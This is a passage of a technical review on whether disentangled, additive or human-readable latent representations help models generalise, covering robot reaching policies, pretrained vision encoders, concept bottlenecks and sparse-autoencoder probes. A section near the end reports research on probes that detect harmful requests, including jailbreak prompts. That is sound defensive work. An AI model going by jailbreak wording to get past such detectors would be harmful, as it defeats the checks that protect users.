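Reconstruction error also predicted success with colours new only to the policy, but not with colours new to the encoder. Generalisation scores take much less computation than training policies, since learning to reach takes about a thousand times as much as learning to predict the factors. But the score has to be measured under the same kind of shift that the policy will face. In the table, readout accuracy on colours new to the encoder barely predicts success with colours new only to the policy.

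The weak correlations with disentanglement disappeared once Träuble and colleagues compared encoders with similar readout accuracy, and so did disentanglement's apparent effect on learning speed.

An ordinary policy network may have nothing built in that makes it use separate coordinates, so Träuble and colleagues trained half of the policies with a penalty on the absolute size of the first layer's weights. This encourages a network to rely less on inputs it doesn't need. The penalty improved success under both kinds of shift but somewhat worsened performance in training, especially on pushing. Even with the penalty, there was no clear link between disentanglement and success.

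The reaching policies also worked with a new shape. When a sphere in a familiar colour replaced the cube, every policy brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average. When the colour was new to the encoder as well, almost 70% of the policies did. However, reaching requires little information about shape, so an encoder could misrepresent the sphere and still locate it well enough.

### On the real robot

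Träuble and colleagues ran 960 of the reaching policies on the real robot without further training. Many reached a red cube. Policies did better on the robot if they had handled new colours well in simulation, or if their encoders had high generalisation scores. Encoders trained with noise again had an advantage.

They then chose 50 policies whose encoders had high scores on real photographs and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% placed the finger within 5 cm of the cube. This figure covers only the selected policies, and selecting them used labelled photographs, although training did not. Policies selected in a similar way could push a real cube to its target, but the only evidence is recorded episodes, with no success rate.

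### From correlation to cause

The two studies provide stronger support for a causal claim about noise than for one about disentanglement. Dittadi and colleagues chose which encoders would receive noisy images, and they combined both options, noise and no noise, with every other setting. The two groups therefore differed systematically only in the noise.

Disentanglement was not assigned in this way but varied with the training method, the settings and the random seed, all of which could also change what the latents contained. In the first study, boosted trees also predicted the factors in familiar images more accurately when they used encoders with higher DCI and MIG scores. Some of these encoders' advantage with new colours may therefore have come from more complete information.

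Träuble and colleagues' adjustment addresses this problem for the agents, and after it there is no sign of a separate benefit. But the adjustment may hide part of a real benefit, as Nai and colleagues' adjustment for the puzzles may, and rotating the latents would again be a more direct test. The generalisation score is useful to someone who only wants to choose an encoder, whatever causes the correlation.

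### Large pretrained encoders

Robotics researchers now often use encoders pretrained on huge image collections. Recent comparisons of these encoders test shifts similar to those in the two studies, but rarely measure disentanglement.

*Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) compared two pretrained encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP, with one trained from scratch alongside the agent. On a task of picking up objects, the encoder trained from scratch did best when only the objects and their positions were new. When the table was also replaced with a darker wooden one, its agent did worse than one acting at random. The most robust agent used DINOv2 with only its last layers retrained, and lost 28% of its performance. In simulated driving, bad weather and darkness reduced performance by 87% for the agent trained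 from scratch and by 33% for the agent with a frozen DINOv2.

An encoder trained only on the robot's task has not been trained on images of a darker table, but DINOv2's 142 million training images probably include similar scenes. With large-scale pretraining, such a shift may therefore be outside the policy's training data but not the encoder's. Fully retraining the pretrained encoders on the task removed most of their advantage under the most severe shifts.

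However, pretraining does not always help. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained agents to find objects in simulated houses, then changed the houses' appearance but not their layout. They compared agents that learn actions directly (PPO) with agents that learn a model of the world and plan with it (TD-MPC2). The table gives success rates.

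| Agent | Encoder | Training house | New surfaces, lighting and sky | New objects and clutter as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Trained from scratch | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| PPO | Frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| PPO | Frozen I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| PPO | Frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| TD-MPC2 | Trained from scratch | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| TD-MPC2 | Frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

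MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, was no better than training from scratch. When Srivastava and colleagues changed one factor at a time, new wall, floor and ceiling materials lowered success the most on average, from 0.94 to 0.66. New lighting lowered it only to 0.92.

*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado et al., 2026) is the closest recent test of imposed structure. It added a slot layer to a frozen DINOv2, so robot policies received ten slots instead of 196 feature vectors. In simulation, the slots raised success from 27% to 48% with new textures and from 52% to 71% with new lighting, but lowered it from 39% to 21% with extra objects in the scene. On a real robot, they raised average success in changed conditions from 7% to 28%.

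The failures with extra objects happened because features of those objects leaked into the slots that held the gripper or the target. In a version pretrained on robot videos, using 20 slots instead of 10 raised success with extra objects to 60% but lowered success in familiar scenes from 76% to about 61%. The slot layer also received its own training and reduced the number of inputs to the policy, so separating objects may not account for the whole gain.

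Policies that use the same frozen encoder can differ greatly in how well they transfer from simulation to a real robot. In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) trained some policies directly by reinforcement learning on images and others to imitate a teacher that had access to the simulator's exact state. Both kinds received features from a frozen DINOv3, DINOv2's successor, and did similarly well in simulation. On a real robot, the directly trained policy inserted a peg in 66.7% of attempts and the imitator in 23.3%. Since the encoder was the same, the difference came from how the policies had learned to use its latents.

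## Additive, orthogonal structure in large pretrained vision models

Several robots in the last section used encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP, whose pretraining has no penalty that favours separate factors. Their latents may still have a useful structure. In 2026, Uselis and colleagues proved that simple probes can generalise perfectly and consistently to new combinations of factors only if each latent is a sum of one vector per factor, and changing different factors moves the latent in perpendicular directions. Large pretrained models partly have this structure, and probes on the models closest to it are more accurate on new combinations. However, the proof assumes exact consistency, which real models can at best approximate, and comparing models that are already trained can't show that adding the structure would improve a model.

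### Three requirements

Take pictures that vary in k factors with two values each, which gives 2ᵏ combinations. The encoder stays fixed, and a linear probe for each factor learns from the latents of only some combinations. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination, some point in the latent space makes the probes output it.
- **Transferability:** probes trained on any valid subset of the combinations are right about all of them.
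- **Stability:** retraining on a different valid subset changes nothing, so the probes give the same probabilities for every input.

In one version of the theorem, a subset is valid if it contains one more than half of all combinations. In another, it must consist of one combination and all those that differ from it in a single factor. With ten factors there are 1,024 combinations, of which the first version uses 513 and the second uses 11.

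If the probes are linear and trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss, the latent of a combination c = (c₁, …, c_k) must be

z(c) = u₁(c₁) + u₂(c₂) + … + u_k(c_k)

where uᵢ(cᵢ) is the vector for the value cᵢ of factor i. Changing a square into a heart then moves the latent by the same shift, whatever the colour or size. The shift for one factor must also be at right angles to the shift for any other. Rotating the latent space preserves both properties, so the factors don't need their own coordinates, as they do in a disentangled VAE.

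### An example with four pictures

Write z₁₀ for the latent of a picture in which factor 1 has the value 1 and factor 2 has the value 0. Suppose

z₀₀ = (0, 0), z₁₀ = (2, 0), z₀₁ = (0, 1), z₁₁ = (2, 1)

and train a probe for factor 1 on the first three. Gradient descent tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, which stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Here that is the line x = 1, and the unseen z₁₁ falls on the correct side.

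If z₀₁ moves to (−1.5, 1), z₁₁ has to move to (2, 0) + (−1.5, 1) = (0.5, 1) for the latents to remain sums. The two shifts, (2, 0) and (−1.5, 1), are then no longer at right angles. z₀₀ and z₁₀ are still the closest examples, so the boundary stays at x = 1 and the probe now gets z₁₁ wrong.

The line x + 1.5y = 1 correctly separates the latents of all four pictures, so the latents contain the answer in linear form. But whether training finds that line depends on which picture is missing.

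| Picture left out | Boundary, right angles | Boundary, slanted | Slanted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁₁ | x = 1 | x = 1 | Wrong |
| z₀₁ | x = 1 | x + 1.5y = 1 | Correct |
| z₁₀ | x = 1 | x + 1.5y = 1 | Correct |
| z₀₀ | x = 1 | x = −0.5 | Wrong |

### Why the structure follows, and the converse

The proof is easiest to follow with the smaller training sets. In a set made of one combination and its k single-factor changes, exactly one example has the other value of factor i. Because it is alone on its side of the boundary, it must be one of the examples that determine the margin. Every combination is this lone example in some valid set, and by stability all these sets give the same boundary. Every latent, on either side, must therefore lie at the same distance from the boundary for factor i.

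A maximum-margin boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line between the lone example and the region spanned by the examples on the other side. Uselis and colleagues show that this line must end at the example that differs from the lone one only in factor i. Changing factor i therefore always shifts the latent by the same vector, perpendicular to the boundary, so each latent is a sum of one vector per factor. Changing factor j must leave the latent's distance to that boundary the same, so its shift is parallel to the boundary and perpendicular to the shift for factor i.

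The converse also holds for two-valued factors. If the latent of every combination is a sum of one shift per factor, and the shifts are at right angles to each other, maximum-margin probes trained on any valid subset classify every combination correctly. Two examples on opposite sides of the boundary for factor i differ by that factor's shift and perhaps by other shifts at right angles to it, which can only increase the distance. Twins, which differ only in factor i, are therefore the closest pairs, and one pair in the training set is enough to fix the boundary. With k factors there are 2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs of twins, so any training set with more than 2ᵏ⁻¹ examples contains a complete pair.

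This doesn't yet tell anyone how to build such an encoder, because the latents of unseen combinations have to fit the pattern too.

### How strong the stability requirement is

If z₁₁ in the right-angled example moves from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), the latents are no longer sums, but a probe for either factor, trained on any three of the pictures, still classifies the fourth correctly. The boundary shifts only slightly between training sets, for instance from x = 1 to x = 1.05. The exact structure is needed for identical probabilities, but not for accuracy on new combinations.

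Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation. They also construct latents that linear probes can classify perfectly even though an additive model explains as little as 32% of the variation. They require stability because without it, boundaries can pass arbitrarily close to the examples, and retraining can divide the space in a completely different way. Some limit on this is reasonable for a robust model, but a weaker one would presumably allow geometry that is less strictly additive and orthogonal.

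The theorem also assumes that only the probes are retrained. In practice, an encoder is trained once on one dataset, and the theorem doesn't describe how its latents would change if it were trained on a different one.

### Room for many factors

Perfect linear probes for k factors need at least k dimensions. A linear probe for a two-valued factor divides the latent space with one straight boundary. In two dimensions, three such boundaries create at most seven regions, one too few for the eight combinations of three factors. The number of values per factor doesn't change this minimum, because a hundred sizes can lie along one line.

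If each probe must give one score to every match and another to every mismatch, k factors with n values each require 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions. For ten factors with 100 values each, this stricter design needs 991 dimensions instead of 10, while a common version of CLIP has only 768.

### How close existing models come

Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in several versions of CLIP, SigLIP and three generations of DINO. SigLIP is similar to CLIP but has a different training loss, and DINO learns from images without captions. The datasets were coloured dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal, which contains rendered animals with varying backgrounds, sizes and textures.

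To estimate the vector for "red", they averaged the latents of all red pictures and subtracted the overall mean. They then added up the vectors for each picture's factor values and computed R², the share of variation in the latents that these sums explain. They kept only the directions used by linear probes, because pretrained encoders also store a lot of information unrelated to these factors.

They also whitened the latents, which means rescaling them to have equal variance in every direction. Otherwise one high-variance factor can hide the absence of another. In an artificial example with two factors, latents with no information about the second had an R² of 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 after.

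Pretrained models had whitened R² values of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for random baselines, and every model beat the baseline on the same dataset. So the sums explain roughly half of the variation. The rest is spread over many directions, with no obvious simple pattern. R² was broadly similar across models with about 22 million to 3.6 billion parameters, so there is little reason to expect that size alone will make the representations fully additive.

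The absolute cosine between two directions is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are parallel. Between directions for different factors, it averaged about 0.09 to 0.12 in pretrained models and 0.32 in an untrained network. Between directions for values of the same factor, it averaged 0.53 to 0.55 in pretrained models. Random directions in large spaces also tend to have small cosines, averaging about 0.03 in 768 dimensions, so the factors in pretrained models are close to perpendicular but overlap more than random directions would.

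Finally, Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on other combinations. Models with a higher R² were more accurate on all three datasets. The relationship persisted when they trained on anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations, although it flattened where nearly all models did well.

### Why the correlation does not show that imposing the structure would help

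The models differ in training data, size and objective, and any of these could improve both structure and accuracy. The untrained network scores low on both, but it also lacks everything else that training provides.

Whitened R² also falls when the latents contain little information about a factor, as in the artificial example. It therefore partly measures informativeness, which would by itself raise probe accuracy. In the visual puzzles, most of the apparent benefit of disentanglement disappeared once Nai and colleagues compared encoders whose factors were equally easy to read. The same comparison would be useful here.

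Uselis and colleagues suggest R² as a practical way to assess a model, and it can serve that purpose whatever the cause, but a claim about cause requires an experiment. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains that researchers must change the latents and observe the output even to support the narrower claim that a model uses a property that probes can read.

Researchers could test whether imposing additive, orthogonal structure helps by training the same encoder on the same images with and without a penalty for departing from that structure, while withholding some combinations of attributes from both the encoder and the probes. The penalty could work on the training images but not help with the withheld ones, as happened with Tonnaer's symmetry penalty when many combinations were missing.

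### Adjectives and objects that rarely meet

Earlier work on CLIP had found a similar correlation with disentanglement. In *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement* (2024), Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah tested CLIP models on adjective-object pairings that their training data almost certainly lacked. They combined 140 adjectives with 1,000 object names and used an image generator to picture the results, such as a straw bathtub or a fluffy warplane. People removed images that didn't match their pairing. Abbasi and colleagues then searched several public training sets, discarded any pairing whose two words appeared together in a caption, and checked for similar images. The final dataset, ImageNet-AO, contains about 60,000 images of 21,000 pairings.

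CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its latent with the latents of candidate captions, so it needs no trained probe. More accurate models tended to score higher on several disentanglement measures, for both images and text. The table also includes two tests on 3D Shapes. In the first, Abbasi and colleagues found the 100 most important coordinates for each factor and counted how many the factors shared. In the second, they took two images that differed only in the object's colour and swapped important coordinates between their latents until the model matched them to the new colour.

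| Training data | Network | Accuracy, new pairings | Shared coordinates | Coordinates swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | ViT-L/14 | 64.6% | 2 | 40 |
| LAION | ViT-B/16 | 61.6% | 5 | 60 |
| LAION | ViT-B/32 | 61.1% | 7 | 90 |
| OpenAI | ViT-L/14 | 52.3% | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI | ViT-B/16 | 49.2% | 4 | 10 |
| OpenAI | ViT-B/32 | 47.1% | 6 | 30 |
| CC | ResNet-50 | 26.6% | 15 | 200 |
| YFCC | ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 21 | 250 |

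Abbasi and colleagues conclude that disentanglement plays a crucial role in this kind of generalisation. The table supports this less strongly than it first appears to. Among models trained on the same data, the more accurate ones shared fewer coordinates and needed fewer swaps. However, the OpenAI models were at least 12 percentage points less accurate than the LAION models, but needed far fewer swaps and shared about as many coordinates. Much of the overall trend comes from the last two networks, which have a different architecture and much smaller training sets.

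They also tested addition directly by adding the text latent for an adjective such as "striped" to the latent of an image, then finding the image whose latent was closest to the sum. That image showed the right object with the right adjective in 36% of cases for the best model and 9% for the worst.

Abbasi and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from language. Words are separate units, so text latents separate easily, and matching captions with pictures carries that separation over to the image encoder. Consistent with this, text latents were more disentangled than image latents. But captions can't be the only source, because the DINO models show partial additive structure without them.

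Uselis and colleagues also tested models on 3,243 ImageNet-AO images, using captions instead of trained probes. Models with a higher R² were again more accurate. This helps to answer the objection that the combinations in their main survey, though new to the probes, may have resembled something in the encoder's training data.

### More pictures or more combinations

Many plausible pairings, such as "tiny seat", are rare or missing even in LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers from scratch on two labelled factors at a time and controlled which pairings appeared, to separate the effect of the amount of data from that of its variety.

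The networks were trained on six of the nine pairings of two factors, each with three values, and were almost perfect on those six. On new pairings, digit recognition accuracy in coloured MNIST fell by about 78%. But in every dataset, accuracy on at least one factor fell by only 3% to 17%. Networks often seem to learn to recognise one factor reliably and confuse the other with it.

Quadrupling the number of training images barely helped, and accuracy on new pairings was still 60% to 80% lower. However, this test used only one pairing per value, so the two factors always varied together and no number of images could separate them. The result shows that extra images can't make up for a lack of varied pairings in the most extreme case, but it doesn't show how much extra images would help if training included, say, half of the pairings.

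Adding pairings had a large effect. The table summarises the results across the datasets. Its second column gives the accuracy of probes trained on all pairings, which shows whether the latents contain the factors at all.

| Share of pairings in training | Readable by probes | Accuracy on new pairings | Additive structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | About chance | Weak |
| 25–75% | About 100% | 60–80% | Emerging |
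| Above 75% | About 100% | Above 90% on most datasets | R² above 0.8 |

In the middle row, the latents fully encode both factors, but the classifier trained on some pairings still misclassifies many new ones. The slanted example has the same problem. Since the experimenters chose the pairings, the results show that variety improves both structure and accuracy, but not that the structure causes the gain in accuracy.

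Uselis and colleagues also proved in the 2025 paper that if latents are exact sums and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two pairings per value are enough to build a linear classifier that gets all the other pairings right. With ten values per factor, that is 20 of the 100 pairings. The vectors don't have to be at right angles, because the method works out the vector for each value before building the classifier. In the slanted example, such a method could find x + 1.5y = 1 from any three pictures, whereas ordinary training finds it from only some sets of three.

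With this method, the best pretrained model exceeded 90% on at least one factor in every dataset. CLIP was strongest on colour and DINOv2 on properties such as shape and orientation. No model was perfect throughout. Probes on pretrained models beat the network trained from scratch but, like that network, improved when their training covered more pairings.

### Do capable networks have fractured representations?

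Kumar and colleagues doubt that better performance is a sign of better internal structure. If a network counts apples by one method and bricks by another, they call its concept of counting fractured.

Their main evidence is the pair of networks that draw the same skull. Changing single weights in the evolved network made the mouth taller or shorter, or made one eye wink, and the picture remained a skull. In the network trained by gradient descent, every such change produced meaningless distortions. To check whether this second network looked disordered only because its units were the wrong axes to inspect, as with a rotated latent space, Kumar and colleagues also examined its principal components and moved its weights in random directions, and still found disorder.

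Each network takes a pixel's position as input, so the skull shows its output for every possible input and leaves no unfamiliar ones for testing generalisation. Changing the weights instead shows how well the network could adapt to something new, for example through further training.

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely partly on inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts but failed three times with chickens, ducks and geese, a mistake GPT-4 no longer made. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but not chosen words in a sentence. These are small tests of models that are now old, and the second pair of tasks is not quite equivalent, since changing one word can make the rest of a sentence ungrammatical.

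Kumar and colleagues reply that a later model may pass such tests through wider coverage while staying fractured inside. That may be true, but then good behaviour can't count against the hypothesis, and testing it requires measurements inside the network. They cite some of these measurements, including studies of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. The network tracked the state of the board with many narrow rules, some of which applied only to particular squares, rather than with the general rules of the game.

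They suspect that the order of learning matters. In the evolved network's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before the skull, so later changes could build on it. An earlier experiment supports this: the same kind of evolutionary algorithm produced larger and more complicated networks when it had to reproduce a Picbreeder image as a fixed goal, without people choosing what looked interesting. This makes it less likely that gradient descent alone causes the problem.

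*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) discusses the hypothesis sympathetically and restates it in causal terms. Two representations can be equivalent on all observed data but differ under interventions on the process that generates the data, so an ordinary test set can't reveal the difference.

The most obvious objection is that enough data would solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained to draw many skulls instead of one might find the symmetry they all share, or might just accumulate more fragments with a lower error, but they leave the experiment to future work. In the 2025 results on pairings, ordinary gradient descent produced entangled latents when training covered few pairings and nearly additive ones when it covered most of them. This is some evidence for the first outcome, and it agrees with Kumar and colleagues' expectation that fracture does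 most harm where training data are sparse. But the 2025 measurements concern only the latents just before the classifier, while Kumar and colleagues inspected every layer. The earlier layers could still be fractured even if the final latent is well organised.

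## Latent units with human-readable meanings

A latent space can be additive or symmetrical without any units that a person could name. To get readable units, some researchers train networks to predict named concepts and classify using only those concepts, while others extract readable features from trained language models. Named concepts made a bird classifier more robust to new backgrounds, though it still misidentified almost half of the birds. Probes on features extracted from language models have usually done no better than probes on the raw activations, and often worse on unfamiliar data. The features are more useful for discovering patterns nobody was looking for.

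### Classifying birds from named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) divides a classifier into two parts. An encoder g predicts a list of concepts chosen by people, and a second part f predicts the answer from those concepts alone, so the network computes f(g(x)). For a photograph of a bird, g predicts 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and f picks one of 200 species. A user can correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes.

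There are three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, f learns from the true concepts and receives g's predictions only at test time.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- In joint training, both learn together, minimising the error on the answer plus λ times the error on the concepts. A small λ lets the network alter the concepts if this improves the answer.

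To test robustness, Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own kind of background. Robins, for example, might always appear against the sky. At test time, the species swapped backgrounds. The table compares the errors with those of networks trained and tested on the original photographs.

| Network | Error, original photographs | Error, swapped backgrounds |
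|---|---|---|
| Standard, no concepts | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% |

Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to many species sharing each concept. Birds with black wings appear against many backgrounds in training, so the background predicts wing colour less well than it predicts species. The protection was only partial, as the networks got about 7% of the concepts wrong on swapped backgrounds, or eight per picture, compared with about 3% on the original photographs.

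The gain may come from the extra labels the concept networks learned from, rather than from the bottleneck. Koh and colleagues trained another network to predict species and concepts side by side, without a bottleneck. It had the lowest error on the original photographs (16.2%), but the comparison on swapped backgrounds doesn't include it. They warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily make a network more robust.

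Concepts can improve sample efficiency too. On knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, a sequential network needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard one. On birds, joint training had at most a slight advantage when data were scarce. Koh and colleagues analyse a simple linear case with d inputs and k concepts. With many training examples, the ratio of the independent network's excess error to the standard network's is at most

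((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where σ_C² is the noise in the concepts and σ_Y² the noise in the answer. With 1,000 inputs, ten concepts and σ_Y² = 1, the limit is 0.10 if σ_C² = 0.1 and about 0.5 if σ_C² = 1. A few concepts therefore help most when their labels are much less noisy than the answer.

### Extra information in the concept scores

A named unit may carry more information than its name suggests. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), an early critique, notes that all training pictures of a bird species have the same concept labels. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) points out that some pictures therefore have labels for hidden parts of the bird. An encoder can get such a label right only by inferring it from something else, such as the species, so a unit named "striped chest" may partly detect a particular sparrow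 species.

Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) illustrates it with a task with two concepts, where the answer is yes if at least one is present. Suppose that when the first concept is absent, its score is 0.1 if the second is also absent and 0.3 if the second is present. Both scores round to "absent", so the concept prediction is correct. But the score also reveals whether the second concept is present, which determines the answer when the first is absent.

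Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before classification removes this hidden signal. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such "hard" bottlenecks as an ad hoc limit on information. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best that the true concepts allow. For example, a model that reaches 85% when the true concepts allow at most 80% has 5 points of leakage. When a model relies on leakage, correcting a concept can reduce accuracy because it overwrites the hidden signal. Koh and colleagues saw a mild case of this on the X-rays, where replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error of a joint network with λ = 0.01.

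A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that the concepts explain the model's prediction. Of the four designs in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the one with almost no leakage predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tests the explanation more directly by checking whether the displayed concept scores are enough to reconstruct a model's predictions. It finds a gap for concept bottleneck models, though part of the gap may come from differences in training.

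*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are usually incomplete. When trained on the bird pictures with only 22 concepts, an independent network reached 47.6% accuracy. A network with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. Its training also rewarded correct answers when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones, so it still responded properly to corrections.

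The two networks also used the concepts in similar ways. On average, they shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted units for each species, about as many as two independent networks with different random seeds. Without the extra training term, they shared only 2.0.

These results show that a network can leak and still use its concepts. They provide little evidence about unfamiliar pictures, since the 500 unnamed units could encode the background. Espinosa Zarlenga considers such shortcuts a legitimate concern, but not one specific to concept models. The swapped backgrounds provide a little evidence on this point, because joint and independent training had the same error even though joint training gives a network more opportunity to leak.

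### Sparse features in language models

Concept bottlenecks require someone to choose the concepts and label them. Sparse autoencoders look for features without labels, usually in a language model that has finished training. The model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, its activation h, at every layer. The autoencoder encodes h as a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and reconstructs it as b + Dz. The columns of D form the dictionary, with one direction per feature, and b is a constant. Training minimises

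‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ · Σ|zᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features. Many newer versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of z.

The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, that a language model represents far more concepts than it has units. This is possible if each concept is a direction and only a few are active at once. A single unit would then help represent many concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. A dictionary with enough directions could give each concept its own.

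The penalty is lower for such a dictionary when concepts occur separately. Suppose "French" is the direction (1, 0) and "legal text" is (0, 1). A French recipe has the activation (1, 0), and a dictionary with these directions encodes it with one feature of size 1, for a penalty of 1. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs two features of size 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. But if every text is a French contract, every activation is (1, 1). The first dictionary then has a penalty of 2 and the rotated one only 1.41, because one of its features points in that direction. Features therefore tend to represent combinations of concepts that occur together in the training text.

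People or language models name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. A convincing name does not prove that the model being studied learned the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites experiments on language models with random weights. In several settings, features from these models had interpretability scores similar to those of features from trained models.

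### Probes on 113 datasets

If readable features are a good inductive bias, probes that use them should need fewer labels or cope better with new conditions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. The team used activations from the final token of each text, mainly in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. To build each sparse probe, they chose the 16 or 128 sparse-autoencoder features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

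The competing methods were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network, all using raw activations. To avoid choosing methods by their test results, Kantamneni and colleagues used validation data to select the best method for each dataset, then measured whether adding sparse probes to the options improved the test result. Validation data are misleading when labels are noisy or the test set comes from a different distribution, so in those cases they compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression.

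| Condition | Range tested | Result for sparse probes |
|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Up to 1,024 examples | Chosen for 14 datasets, average slightly worse |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Distribution shift | 8 datasets, with changes such as translation | Generally worse than logistic regression |

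Earlier work at the AI company Anthropic had found a slight advantage for sparse probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that using this highest activation raised the share of datasets on which sparse probes beat raw-activation probes from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they also let the raw-activation probes use the whole text, through a simple attention mechanism, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

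### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more detailed comparison on one task, recognising whether a user is asking for something harmful. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, wording meant to get around a model's safety training. Others contained harmful text but asked for something harmless, such as counting its words. The out-of-distribution test used prompts from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests.

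Smith and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. A linear probe on raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. No single sparse feature could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features were almost perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

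The sparse features helped the raw probe to some extent. In an early version of the data, one of the best features for telling the classes apart responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the raw probe might have learned these differences and generalised less well.

### What a readable feature leaves out

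An autoencoder can discard information that matters only in unfamiliar cases. Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the reconstruction, b + Dz. Compared with probes trained on the original activation, these lost 0.0018 of AUC on familiar prompts and 0.048 on new ones. Choosing too few features can't explain the loss, because the probes could use every feature. Dropping a small component adds little to the reconstruction error, as with the VAEs that left out the cube's rotation.

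A feature can also be narrower than its name. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, the task is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on the English texts but 0.64 on their French translations. It did not respond to the French phrase at all.

A general feature can stop activating on cases that a more specific feature covers, a problem called absorption. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, give the example of a feature for words starting with S that comes to cover only the short ones. If another feature already represents a particular word, it can also encode that the word starts with S, and leaving the general feature off reduces the sparsity penalty. The information is still in the code, but a probe that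 uses only the general feature will miss it.

### When using few features should help

Limiting the number of features a probe can use protects against spurious cues if the true signal sits in one strong feature and the spurious cues are weak and spread across many. Suppose the true signal is a feature with the value +3 for one class and −3 for the other. Twenty other features are +1 for the first class and −1 for the second, but only in the training data. A maximum-margin probe on all 21 features gives the true signal three times the weight of each spurious feature. If the spurious features all reverse at test time, a positive example scores 3 × 3 − 20 × 1 = −11 and is misclassified. A probe that uses only the feature with the largest difference between classes still classifies it correctly, because that feature is the true signal.

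Now suppose the twenty weak features carry the true signal and the strong one is spurious. When the strong feature reverses, the full probe scores 20 × 1 − 3 × 3 = 11 and is right, while the one-feature probe is wrong. Harmful intent may be closer to this second case, since it could depend on many small clues. Smith and colleagues give this as one possible explanation, and another is that the autoencoders miss the right concepts.

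A human-readable feature can still track a spurious cue. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature with an AUC of 0.82 that responded mainly to punctuation. The AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop. On three of the shifted datasets, they also used language models to remove features that looked irrelevant. This raised the AUC on two of them by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it.

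A single feature did help with systematic labelling errors. In a set of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels. On those sentences, one feature for ungrammatical text matched the vote more often than a probe on 128 features, which did considerably better than logistic regression on raw activations. The autoencoder had learned this feature without using the faulty labels. Over all the sentences, the three methods were about equally accurate, so the single feature must have done worse where the labels were right.

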